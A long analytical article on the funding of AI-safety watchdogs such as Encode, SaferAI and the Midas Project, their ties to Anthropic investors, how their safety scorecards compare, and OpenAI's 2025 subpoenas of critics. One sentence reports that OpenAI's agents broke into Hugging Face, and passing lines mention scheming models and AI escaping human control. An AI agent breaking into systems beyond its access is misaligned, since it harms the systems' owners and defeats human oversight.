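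The totals include the early awards, which the fund calls speculation grants and makes while an application is still under review. It then subtracts them from the final amount, so Encode was due $516,000 altogether, not $750,000. The totals are recommendations, and the fund warns that Tallinn might not finalize some of them if the logistics are too difficult, so the early awards are more certain.

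The fund recommended $200,000 for SaferAI regardless of outside donations, and Tallinn would match each dollar the group raised elsewhere by the end of 2025, up to another $111,000. The fund says it offers such pledges partly to make grantees more independent, and they do give a group a reason to find other supporters. But matching also doubles the value of other donors' gifts, so it reduces a watchdog's dependence on Tallinn only if those donors give again after the matching ends.

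The recommenders shield the watchdogs from Tallinn, though less than a blind trust would. A report that annoyed him wouldn't automatically lose its author funding, because the people who score the next application may have liked it. But Tallinn decides how much weight each recommender gets, he could adjust the final amounts in 2025, and he can still make grants that the process didn't endorse.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $31,000 for the Midas Project and $95,000 for SaferAI, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SaferAI's recommended grant more than tripled the next year. The Midas Project does not appear on the 2025 list, but that list leaves out some of the round's recommendations, so this is weak evidence that the group got nothing.

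For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, again with Tallinn as funder, and expected to announce the results of its main round in September. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, lists $195,000 from the fund in May 2026 and $451,000 in October on its *Funders* page. Encode still names the fund as a supporter but gives no dates or amounts, so its page doesn't show whether the money continued after 2025.

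Groups must reapply in each round, with no guarantee that they will be funded again, and the fund changes its recommenders each time. A watchdog that relies on the fund therefore has to persuade a partly new set of people every year. This is stressful for a small organization, but it also prevents a recommender who dislikes a group from influencing its funding for long.

### What the grants are worth to each group

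The three 2025 recommendations total about $1.2 million, or 3.5% of the $34.33 million in the round. That sum is negligible to Tallinn but was large for the recipients.

The Midas Project's case is the easiest to work out because the group published its finances in late 2024. The $31,000 grant was its largest from an institution and had not yet arrived. If the group's roughly $50,000 in cash and pending grants included the full $31,000, the grant made up about 62% of its resources and would have paid for more than seven months of work. The fund gave the group roughly a fifth of the $150,000 or so it had requested and did not explain why.

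The figure predates *The OpenAI Files* and shows how dependent the group was when it started. The share has surely changed since then. Even in 2024, most of the money the group had already received came from individuals.

Encode's $516,000 grant is much larger in dollars but probably a smaller share of its budget. A group with about ten staff likely spends at least $1 million a year, so the grant would cover about half of that or less. Encode also has more funders to rely on, since it names six other institutions, including the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. Without amounts, though, it's unclear whether those six together give more than Tallinn does.

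SaferAI hasn't announced its total budget either. The full $311,000 would be 31% of its 2025 spending if it spent $1 million that year, and under 16% if it spent $2 million.

On paper, AI Lab Watch was the most financially dependent, although it had launched without a funder. A $371,000 grant would have paid Stein-Perlman a $120,000 salary for about three years, so a shortage of money is not the obvious reason he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

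The fund also tries to influence other donors. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it listed what its recommenders would have given with more money and invited others to fill the gap. It suggested up to $170,000 more for Encode and up to $240,000 more for SaferAI. The list helps both groups, but donors who follow it are not fully independent supporters, since they all rely on the judgment of the same twelve people.

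### Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in the 2021 Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

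Karnofsky's marriage is a weaker tie to Anthropic than the shares, although people tend to find it more interesting. He no longer runs Coefficient Giving, and a family link gives the foundation no money if Anthropic prospers. Still, selling the shares would not remove the influence of personal ties. Former colleagues trust one another and share assumptions about which companies are responsible, and a foundation's staff may find it awkward to fund an attack on their former boss's employer.

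The evidence does not connect Coefficient Giving to any of the four groups. Encode doesn't name it as a funder, and the Midas Project's biggest institutional grant by late 2024 came from Tallinn's fund. SaferAI does not publish a full list of its funders, so a link there can't be ruled out. Coefficient Giving matters more to larger organizations in the same field. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. That is about 30 times the combined amount recommended for Encode, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch in Tallinn's 2025 funding round.

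The Future of Life Institute, another of Encode's funders, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 for research on AI safety. Musk now runs xAI and has spent years in litigation against OpenAI, so OpenAI has treated this link as a reason for suspicion. The tie is weak, because Musk made the gift five years before Encode existed and eight years before he founded xAI, and it went to research grants. The money could influence Encode today only if the institute hoped for more from Musk or was grateful enough to steer its grantees on his behalf.

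Two of the seven institutions that Encode names as funders are connected to the same Anthropic investor, Tallinn, though this closer link has attracted less attention. One of them is the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. The institute has its own money and staff, so the two aren't a single funder, but they aren't fully separate either. The amounts are also hard for outsiders to find, because the institute's *2025 Grants* page describes only some of the institutional grants it made that year.

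### New money from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, most of the money for AI safety came from people who had made their fortunes outside AI, like Jaan Tallinn at Skype and Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook. AI companies have now created a new set of much richer donors.

Before the listing, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder held about 240 million shares. Their combined holdings were then worth roughly $98 billion. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and if they gave 1% of those holdings to AI safety, the donation would be 28 times the size of Tallinn's whole 2025 round. Anthropic's other employees are already important donors and provided about a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Encode has received donations from ordinary employees of every frontier AI company, and says these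 donors "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated".

An employee's gift can be sincere and still create a conflict of interest. Someone at Anthropic who wants strict rules for the whole industry may be more willing to fund criticism of OpenAI than of her own employer.

In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $50 million for 163 community organizations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. It was the foundation's second fund of that size in two years. The average grant is about $307,000, close to what Tallinn's fund recommended for SaferAI. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's products or none. The money is for social services, the arts and local journalism, not for monitoring AI companies. But local news organizations and community groups can also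 criticize OpenAI, and some now have a direct tie to it.

These ties make the field's income depend on the share prices of the companies it watches. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026), Austin Chen asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate that the chance was 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees clearly do. Suppose a watchdog has four such donors, who each hold $10 million in AI shares and give away 1% of their holdings a year. The crash would cut its annual income from $400,000 to $80,000, and having several donors would not protect it because their holdings would all fall together. Another person Chen consulted thought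 this might matter less than it seems, since safety work may be less urgent if AI has stalled.

### What the donor policies exclude

The Midas Project and Encode both have rules against taking money from AI developers and their executives, but the rules differ in what else they cover. The Midas Project may also decline any gift that could reasonably compromise its editorial independence, or appear to. Encode's rule would also exclude donations from companies outside AI, such as supermarkets, but it has no general clause covering other gifts.

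| Source of the gift | The Midas Project | Encode |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer | Refused | Refused |
| One of its executives | Refused | Refused |
| One of its other employees | Not named in the rule | Accepted |
| An outside shareholder | Not named in the rule | Not named in the rule |
| A foundation with family or staff links to a developer | Not named in the rule | Not named in the rule |

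Both rules exclude direct ties but not indirect ones. Tallinn isn't an Anthropic employee or executive, so neither rule plainly covers him, although he may have more money at stake than most of the company's managers. The Midas Project could refuse his money under its general clause, but the clause is worded with "may", so the group decides each case and outsiders can't predict the decision.

Job titles are an awkward way to decide whose donations to accept, even within one company. Transformer reported that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave money to one of the political committees linked to Public First Action. It is debatable whether that job makes him an executive. An engineer who joined in 2021 might also own far more stock than an executive hired last spring, yet under its rule Encode would accept the engineer's gift and refuse the executive's.

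Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where it should go, but the charity legally makes the grant. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 this way in January 2025, separately from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If an Anthropic co-founder gave to Encode this way, the money would come from a charity that no rule mentions. The OpenAI Foundation raises a similar difficulty because it is a nonprofit that controls an AI company, not an AI company itself. Neither watchdog would be likely to accept its money, but in refusing it they would be relying more on the intent of their rules than on the wording.

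Refusing gifts from all shareholders in AI developers would not work either. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on December 21, 2026. Anyone with a fund that tracks the index will then own a little of Anthropic, including foundations with no interest in AI and quite possibly the watchdogs' own staff. A better rule would consider how much of a donor's wealth is in AI developers. It could require a watchdog to refuse, or at least announce, any large gift from someone with more than, say, a tenth of their wealth in a company it monitors. Under such a rule, the Midas Project might have had to turn down its largest institutional grant at a time when other institutions were reluctant to support it.

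### Donor disclosure and donor privacy

A watchdog can also accept the money and publish where it came from, as Epoch AI does in unusual detail. Its Funders page lists every donation of $70,000 or more with the donor's name, the date and, nearly always, the amount. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may leave out engagements under $30,000. Epoch AI even discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

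Encode and the Midas Project would refuse much of this money, but a reader can learn far more about Epoch AI's dependence on its funders than about theirs. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the itemized donations with a stated amount. A reader can't calculate a similar share for Encode from its donation page, which lists seven institutions and no amounts. The page names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but a reader would have to look up the fund's own lists to find Tallinn's name beside each grant.

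Transparency about funding is especially hard for a watchdog to argue against, because it demands openness from others. *Transformer* made this complaint about Public First Action in 2026. The group's top policy issue is accountability and transparency, but it passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the donors. The money can't have been Anthropic's, given the limit on how the group may use that gift, and Anthropic is the only donor to the nonprofit that the public knows about. By contrast, Leading the Future, the industry committee on the other side, names all its own donors, although it also funds a nonprofit that does not. (*Transformer* has funder ties of its own. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, was down for $783,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round.)

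Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly to one of the committees, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard". It is, but that is a weak defense for a group that wants to change standard practice. A better argument for privacy is that employees of AI companies who support regulation may fear for their careers if their names appear on a critic's website, and other donors may worry that a company will drag them into a lawsuit. American courts have long taken such fears seriously. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to reveal its members, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Both cases concerned what a government may compel rather than what a watchdog should publish voluntarily, but the danger to donors is the same whoever releases the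 list.

The case for disclosure is also weaker for some groups than for others. *Transformer* conceded that it may not be vital for nonprofits that only argue about issues to name their funders, whereas voters have a strong claim to know who pays for election advertising. A watchdog falls between the two because it doesn't pay for election advertising, but it does choose which companies to accuse and ask the public to believe its accusations.

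Readers can get most of what they need for that purpose without a list of names. A watchdog could publish percentages for every kind of tie, as Transluce does for gifts from developers' employees, and name only the donors who provide a large part of its income. The threshold for naming donors should be a share of the budget instead of a fixed sum. Under Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold, the Midas Project could have left out the $31,000 that was probably more than half of all the money it had.

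## Whether funder ties change what watchdogs publish

Some people in AI safety suspect that funders like Tallinn make the field gentler on the companies they own shares in. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the watchdogs' funders hold a stake in an AI developer.
2. Those funders would rather not pay for work that hurts it.
3. The watchdogs know this, or guess it.
4. So criticism of that developer comes out softer, or nobody funds it.

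Step 4 doesn't strictly follow from the others, because a watchdog can know what a donor would like and still publish a report the donor would dislike. The step has to be checked against what the groups have published.

### The case for influence and the objections

The first step is well documented, at least for Tallinn and Anthropic. But Tallinn's stake in Anthropic matters less to a group that gets most of its money from other sources, and Encode may be one such group.

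A shareholder has an obvious reason to avoid paying for damaging work. Suppose a funder holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares. A report that took a tenth of a percent off the price would cost him $1 million, over three times what Tallinn's fund recommended for SaferAI in 2025. However, few watchdog reports could move a share price at all. Laws are a bigger threat to a developer's profits than scorecards, and of the three groups on Tallinn's 2025 list, Encode, which lobbies for laws, got the largest recommendation. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Anthropic itself endorsed SB 53.)

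Tallinn's own conduct is the best evidence against the idea that he wants to protect Anthropic. He has called for a halt to using AI to build more AI, and he funded the Center for AI Policy, a now-defunct lobbying group that wanted to slow AI development. An investor who backed a company because he believed its safety promises also has a good reason to pay someone to check them.

The watchdogs certainly know the money is Tallinn's, but it is less clear what they would guess he wants. His fund's recommenders read their applications first, and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the three recommenders behind nearly all of Encode's and SaferAI's money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic "a frustrating company" and described its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. An applicant who wanted to please him would have no reason to avoid criticizing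 Anthropic. But he also wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough, so an applicant might guess that readers like him want OpenAI criticized first.

### Instruction, self-censorship and selection

A funder could influence a watchdog in three quite different ways, and they leave different evidence behind.

The crudest way a funder can change what a watchdog publishes is to tell it to drop a subject or soften a finding. Such instructions leave emails and witnesses, and none to any of the four groups has come to light. That is mildly reassuring for a group like Encode, which has about ten staff who could object or talk, but less so for AI Lab Watch, where Stein-Perlman was the only possible witness.

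Researchers can censor themselves without any message from the funder. A researcher choosing between two ideas for a report may pick the one that won't make the next grant application awkward, and may sincerely believe it was the more important one. No document would show this, so the only way to detect it is to compare what a group publishes about its funder's company with what it publishes about other companies, and with what groups that have different funders publish.

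With selection, a funder simply supports groups whose work it already likes, and the others stay small or never start.

The most direct evidence of selection comes from Johnston's 2024 appeal for the Midas Project, in which he passed on feedback that adversarial work was too risky for some institutional funders. That is evidence of an aversion to confrontation in general, not of a wish to protect one developer. By then the Midas Project had campaigned against an AI coding startup and helped lead a petition against OpenAI. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's share price would not have objected to either.

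The evidence is also thin. Johnston wrote in the same appeal that potential funders had never given him specific constructive feedback. His group had received tax-exempt status only that month, and he said most mainstream philanthropic organizations require it, so the group may have missed some funding for administrative reasons. Funders can also have principled doubts about confrontation. Johnston wrote that one of the best arguments against supporting him was the risk that his campaigns would polarize staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns.

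Still, a general dislike of confrontation among funders would help every developer, including Anthropic, whatever shares the funders own. It would tend to produce more scorecards and fewer campaigns. The grants from Tallinn's fund fit this pattern, since SaferAI got three times as much as the Midas Project in 2024. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the fund supported the Midas Project when other institutions hesitated.

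### Comparing three scorecards

Several groups have rated the same companies, so comparing their scorecards provides a rough test of whether funding changes the findings. Tallinn's fund has supported SaferAI since 2024, while AI Lab Watch started without a funder. If Tallinn's money made raters kinder to Anthropic, SaferAI should have favored the company more than AI Lab Watch did.

The SaferAI scores below come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded only what the companies had committed to in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute averaged an expert panel's grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The percentages from AI Lab Watch (2025) combine seven categories, with risk assessment weighted most heavily.

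| | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.64 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 1.06 | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 1.23 | 3% |

Anthropic came first in all three groups' ratings. It led OpenAI by ten points at AI Lab Watch, about half a grade at the Future of Life Institute, and one point at SaferAI. The scales differ, so these gaps are only roughly comparable, but SaferAI, which has the longest record of grants from Tallinn's fund, gave Anthropic the smallest lead. If that funding had made SaferAI favor Anthropic, the gap should have been larger there.

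The raters disagreed much more about other companies. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded the text of the frameworks. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also gave credit for work such as published safety research, where Google DeepMind is strong.

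AI Lab Watch's ranking stays in the same order if all seven categories count equally, with Anthropic at about 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. Stein-Perlman described the weights he used as largely judgment calls, and Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic in three categories: planning, preparing for extreme security, and preventing models from scheming against their developers.

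The comparison's bigger weakness is that AI Lab Watch did not stay unfunded. Tallinn's fund supported it in 2025 and awarded part of the money early, quite possibly before Stein-Perlman published the July scores. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. All three raters have some link to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, so the comparison can only show whether a closer link goes with a more favorable score, not what a rater with no link would have found.

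The scorecards also share material. For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its section on existential risk. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, was one of the seven graders. The institute left all the scoring to this panel and kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell what grades Revanur gave.

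The borrowing doesn't explain Anthropic's first place, though. The institute's overall score is the plain average of six areas, and the borrowed material affects two of them. Averaging the published letter grades for the other four gives Anthropic 2.83, OpenAI 2.25 and Google DeepMind 2.18. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is slightly larger without the borrowed material.

Friendship is harder to rule out as an influence. Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, designed Stein-Perlman's 2025 site, and he announced the site on the forum. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, was the first commenter to question his numbers. People who rate Anthropic, work there or fund the raters often know one another, and they have discussed for years what a responsible AI company would do. The assumptions they share could favor Anthropic on every scorecard without any funder being involved.

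Much of this influence could come through the criteria. A scorecard that rewards a detailed safety framework will favor a company that helped invent such frameworks. A rater who thought the only responsible policy was to stop building frontier models would give every company that builds them an F, including Anthropic.

Anthropic may also rank first because it does more. Some of the differences are easy to verify on paper, though that doesn't show whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for its framework. It was also the only one to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

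Ties other than funding could also influence a rating. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of the twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection. G42 may have scored well simply because it took advice from the people who set the criteria, but SaferAI's role is a more direct conflict of interest than Tallinn's shares in Anthropic.

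### The watchdogs' record on Anthropic

Anthropic ranked first but still scored poorly. SaferAI gave it 34%, and a company that matched the best commitment any competitor had made on each point would have scored 54%. When SaferAI published an earlier version of the ratings, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) named Anthropic as an example of a company that promoted its safety work and still fell far short. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 3% on both scheming and preparing for extreme security.

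SaferAI had criticized Anthropic before that. In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and replaced some precise thresholds with looser descriptions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued publicly that the new policy was weaker and vaguer and left outsiders to take too much on trust. Anthropic's score fell in SaferAI's next ratings. But SaferAI had meanwhile stopped counting research papers and other documents outside the frameworks, which may explain part of the drop.

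Stein-Perlman, who had no funder, appears tougher than SaferAI on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board that is supposed to help keep the company to its mission. In May 2024, less than a month after launching AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman published a post titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". SaferAI later gave Anthropic 75% for having the trust, the highest mark of any company for oversight from outside the board. The difference is consistent with funder influence, but it may also reflect SaferAI's criteria, which SaferAI says record whether a framework describes a safeguard, not whether the safeguard works. On the same basis, it gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90% for board oversight.

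The Midas Project has also criticized Anthropic, notably in Gallagher's 2026 article, which covered Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. Encode, which has spent years getting state laws passed, has disagreed with Anthropic mostly about legislation. In October 2026, during an argument over a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill, Dario Amodei publicly replied to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no law because it would have overridden so many state laws.

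Amodei also defended Anthropic more generally that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei pointed to the company's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away firms controlled by China.

The harshest criticism came from outside the four groups. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe.

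The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said only that it had joined the coalition. Six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz, an Anthropic shareholder, largely funded, gave the center general-support grants in 2022 and 2023. The center later attacked Anthropic at a time when criticism could especially hurt the company's share price. The center's current funders are harder to identify. If Moskovitz's money has since become a small part of its budget, the statement is weaker evidence on whether a dependent group can criticize its funder's company.

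Some of Anthropic's critics also have ties to other AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, signed the statement, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. They may be entirely right about Anthropic, but some of them could gain if its reputation suffered.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. Four months earlier, his institute had ranked Anthropic first for safety. The two positions are compatible, since the institute's highest grade was a C+, but they show that ranking a company first is weak evidence that a watchdog is lenient toward it.

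Anthropic's listing was the largest ever despite the statement. The price might have been higher without it, but nobody can test that. A shareholder deciding whether to fund a small watchdog would have little reason to fear that its reports would greatly reduce the value of their shares.

### What the watchdogs missed or treated lightly

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 is the best test of whether the groups were lenient toward it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company justified the decision mainly by citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

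SaferAI treated this change mildly. Stelling and colleagues had already finished scoring the previous version when Anthropic released the new one, but they discussed the new version in a section on commitments that had weakened over time. For xAI and Google DeepMind, they list weakened passages one by one and identify which scores fell as a result. For example, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions. They give Anthropic's removal of its pledge a short paragraph, citing it as an example of a change that came with "extensive public reasoning" and as evidence that companies can be more open about their revisions.

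That paragraph is accurate. The section was about unexplained changes, and Anthropic had explained this one. (*The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is a strange description of this change.) But Stelling and colleagues also say a framework should commit a company to pausing if it can't meet its safety thresholds. By that standard, deleting the pledge was a bigger loss than a change of verb, and they never say so. Of all the groups' work on Anthropic, this passage looks most like leniency. Outsiders can't know whether SaferAI would have written the same paragraph about OpenAI.

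The Future of Life Institute was much blunter. In its 2026 index, it told Anthropic to reverse the change and quoted reviewers who complained of a "moving goalpost". Yet Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 in the December 2025 edition to 2.66 in July 2026.

This is largely because the overall score averages six areas, so a fall of a whole grade in one area lowers it by only 0.17, and a small improvement elsewhere can cancel that out. The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, but OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, while Meta's rose by 0.22. Any company can break or abandon a promise and lose little on the index if it does well enough in other areas. AI Lab Watch might have treated the change differently, but Stein-Perlman had stopped updating it five months earlier.

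The Midas Project has also focused more on OpenAI than on Anthropic. *The OpenAI Files* and both of the group's allegations under SB 53 concern OpenAI, and it has produced nothing on that scale about Anthropic. Tallinn's shares are a poor explanation for the difference, since his fund's only known grant to the group dates from 2024. Critics also had unusually good material on OpenAI, including former employees who were willing to talk and a safety report in which the company cast doubt on its own compliance. Anthropic mostly revised its commitments before it could violate them, which is harder to turn into an allegation.

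METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, which is the closest thing to a missed breach at the company. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, even as Amodei called for the industry to slow down. None of the four watchdogs, which work from public documents, found this first.

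## What OpenAI demanded in its 2025 subpoenas, and why

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that rivals, above all Elon Musk, were funding the groups that campaigned against its restructuring. Its lawyers looked for evidence by sending non-party subpoenas, which go to people or groups outside the lawsuit. They could do this because OpenAI was already in court with Musk.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued, claiming that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to keep it a nonprofit. He dropped the case that June without giving a reason, according to The American Bazaar, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which rejected the offer.

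OpenAI countersued Musk on April 9, 2025, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign to harm it and help his own company, xAI, through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims that August (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to question outsiders, because secret payments from Musk to its critics could have been part of the harassment. But OpenAI did not mention such payments when it listed his methods at the start of the filing.

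The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk had cut his 26 claims to two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and called the outcome a "calendar technicality".

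### Letters and complaints before the subpoenas

OpenAI first asked about Musk's money when it approached the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a new group that sponsored the California bill AB 501. As introduced in February 2025, the bill could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring, but its author rewrote it in March. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, wrote to the coalition to ask who funded it and whether it was working with Musk. She explained that several of its positions "echo themes and language" in his efforts to stop the restructuring.

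The coalition denied receiving any money from Musk. Its spokesperson said its funders included the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who had died the year before. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) found no other definite sign of a link to Musk.

Two weeks later, OpenAI made a similar argument to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned him in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI wrote that powerful detractors who stood to profit from its failure had "sponsored a false narrative", and that three of the petition's legal positions echoed those of its competitors.

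Both letters cite similar arguments as a sign of a common backer. The similarity is weak evidence, because anyone who objects to the same restructuring under the same charity law will make similar arguments. More than 30 former OpenAI employees and several Nobel laureates had also asked officials in California and Delaware to stop the restructuring.

In July, OpenAI filed a complaint against the coalition with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. OpenAI alleged multiple violations and hidden ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the group by then.

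OpenAI's lawyers had noticed that the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that "Elon doesn't know anything about it" and that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

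The coalition was still a reasonable place to start. It was too new to have disclosed any funding in tax filings, it used a prominent law firm, and it had sponsored a bill aimed at one company. OpenAI had weaker grounds for suspecting the other recipients.

### Who received a subpoena

At least seven nonprofits have said that OpenAI subpoenaed them. The dates when three of them were subpoenaed aren't public, but those three had spoken about it by October 2025.

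| Recipient | Served in 2025 | Filing in Musk's case | Activity that concerned OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | First attempt by July | None reported | Sponsored AB 501 |
| Encode and Nathan Calvin | Early August | Court brief | Campaigned against the restructuring and for SB 53 |
| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston | August 19 | None | Published *The OpenAI Files* and organized an open letter |
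| Future of Life Institute and Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on October 2 | None reported | Campaigned on AI risk and funded Encode |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October | None reported | Asked the attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets |
| Ekō | By October | None | Ran a petition on OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By October | None | Helped with the Not For Private Gain campaign |

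*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin, Encode's general counsel, got two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to him. Calvin says a deputy's visit during dinner surprised him, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon also said that the company's law firm had used its standard delivery service and that deputies often do this work part-time.

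Johnston was in California when a process server knocked on his door in Oklahoma, and his roommate texted him about it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the server worked for a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the Midas Project.

Of the seven groups, only Encode is known to have filed anything in the lawsuit. It had submitted an amicus brief, which lets an outsider give the court its view without becoming a party to the case. Encode's brief addressed whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Delaware's attorney general also submitted an amicus brief.

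Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups against the restructuring. But OpenAI itself said it subpoenaed groups other than Encode because they had run campaigns, and Kwon did not point to any court filings by them.

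The timing of the subpoenas has raised suspicion about OpenAI's motives. Encode received its subpoenas while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September. The Midas Project received its subpoenas two months after publishing *The OpenAI Files*, before officials in California and Delaware had decided whether to allow the restructuring. However, OpenAI had filed its counterclaims only in April, and a company preparing for trial would have been collecting evidence that summer anyway.

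### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published the nine requests sent to Calvin, and the subpoena to Johnston, to show that OpenAI's real interest was Musk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests in full. The requests and the recipients' accounts show that OpenAI wanted documents on four subjects.

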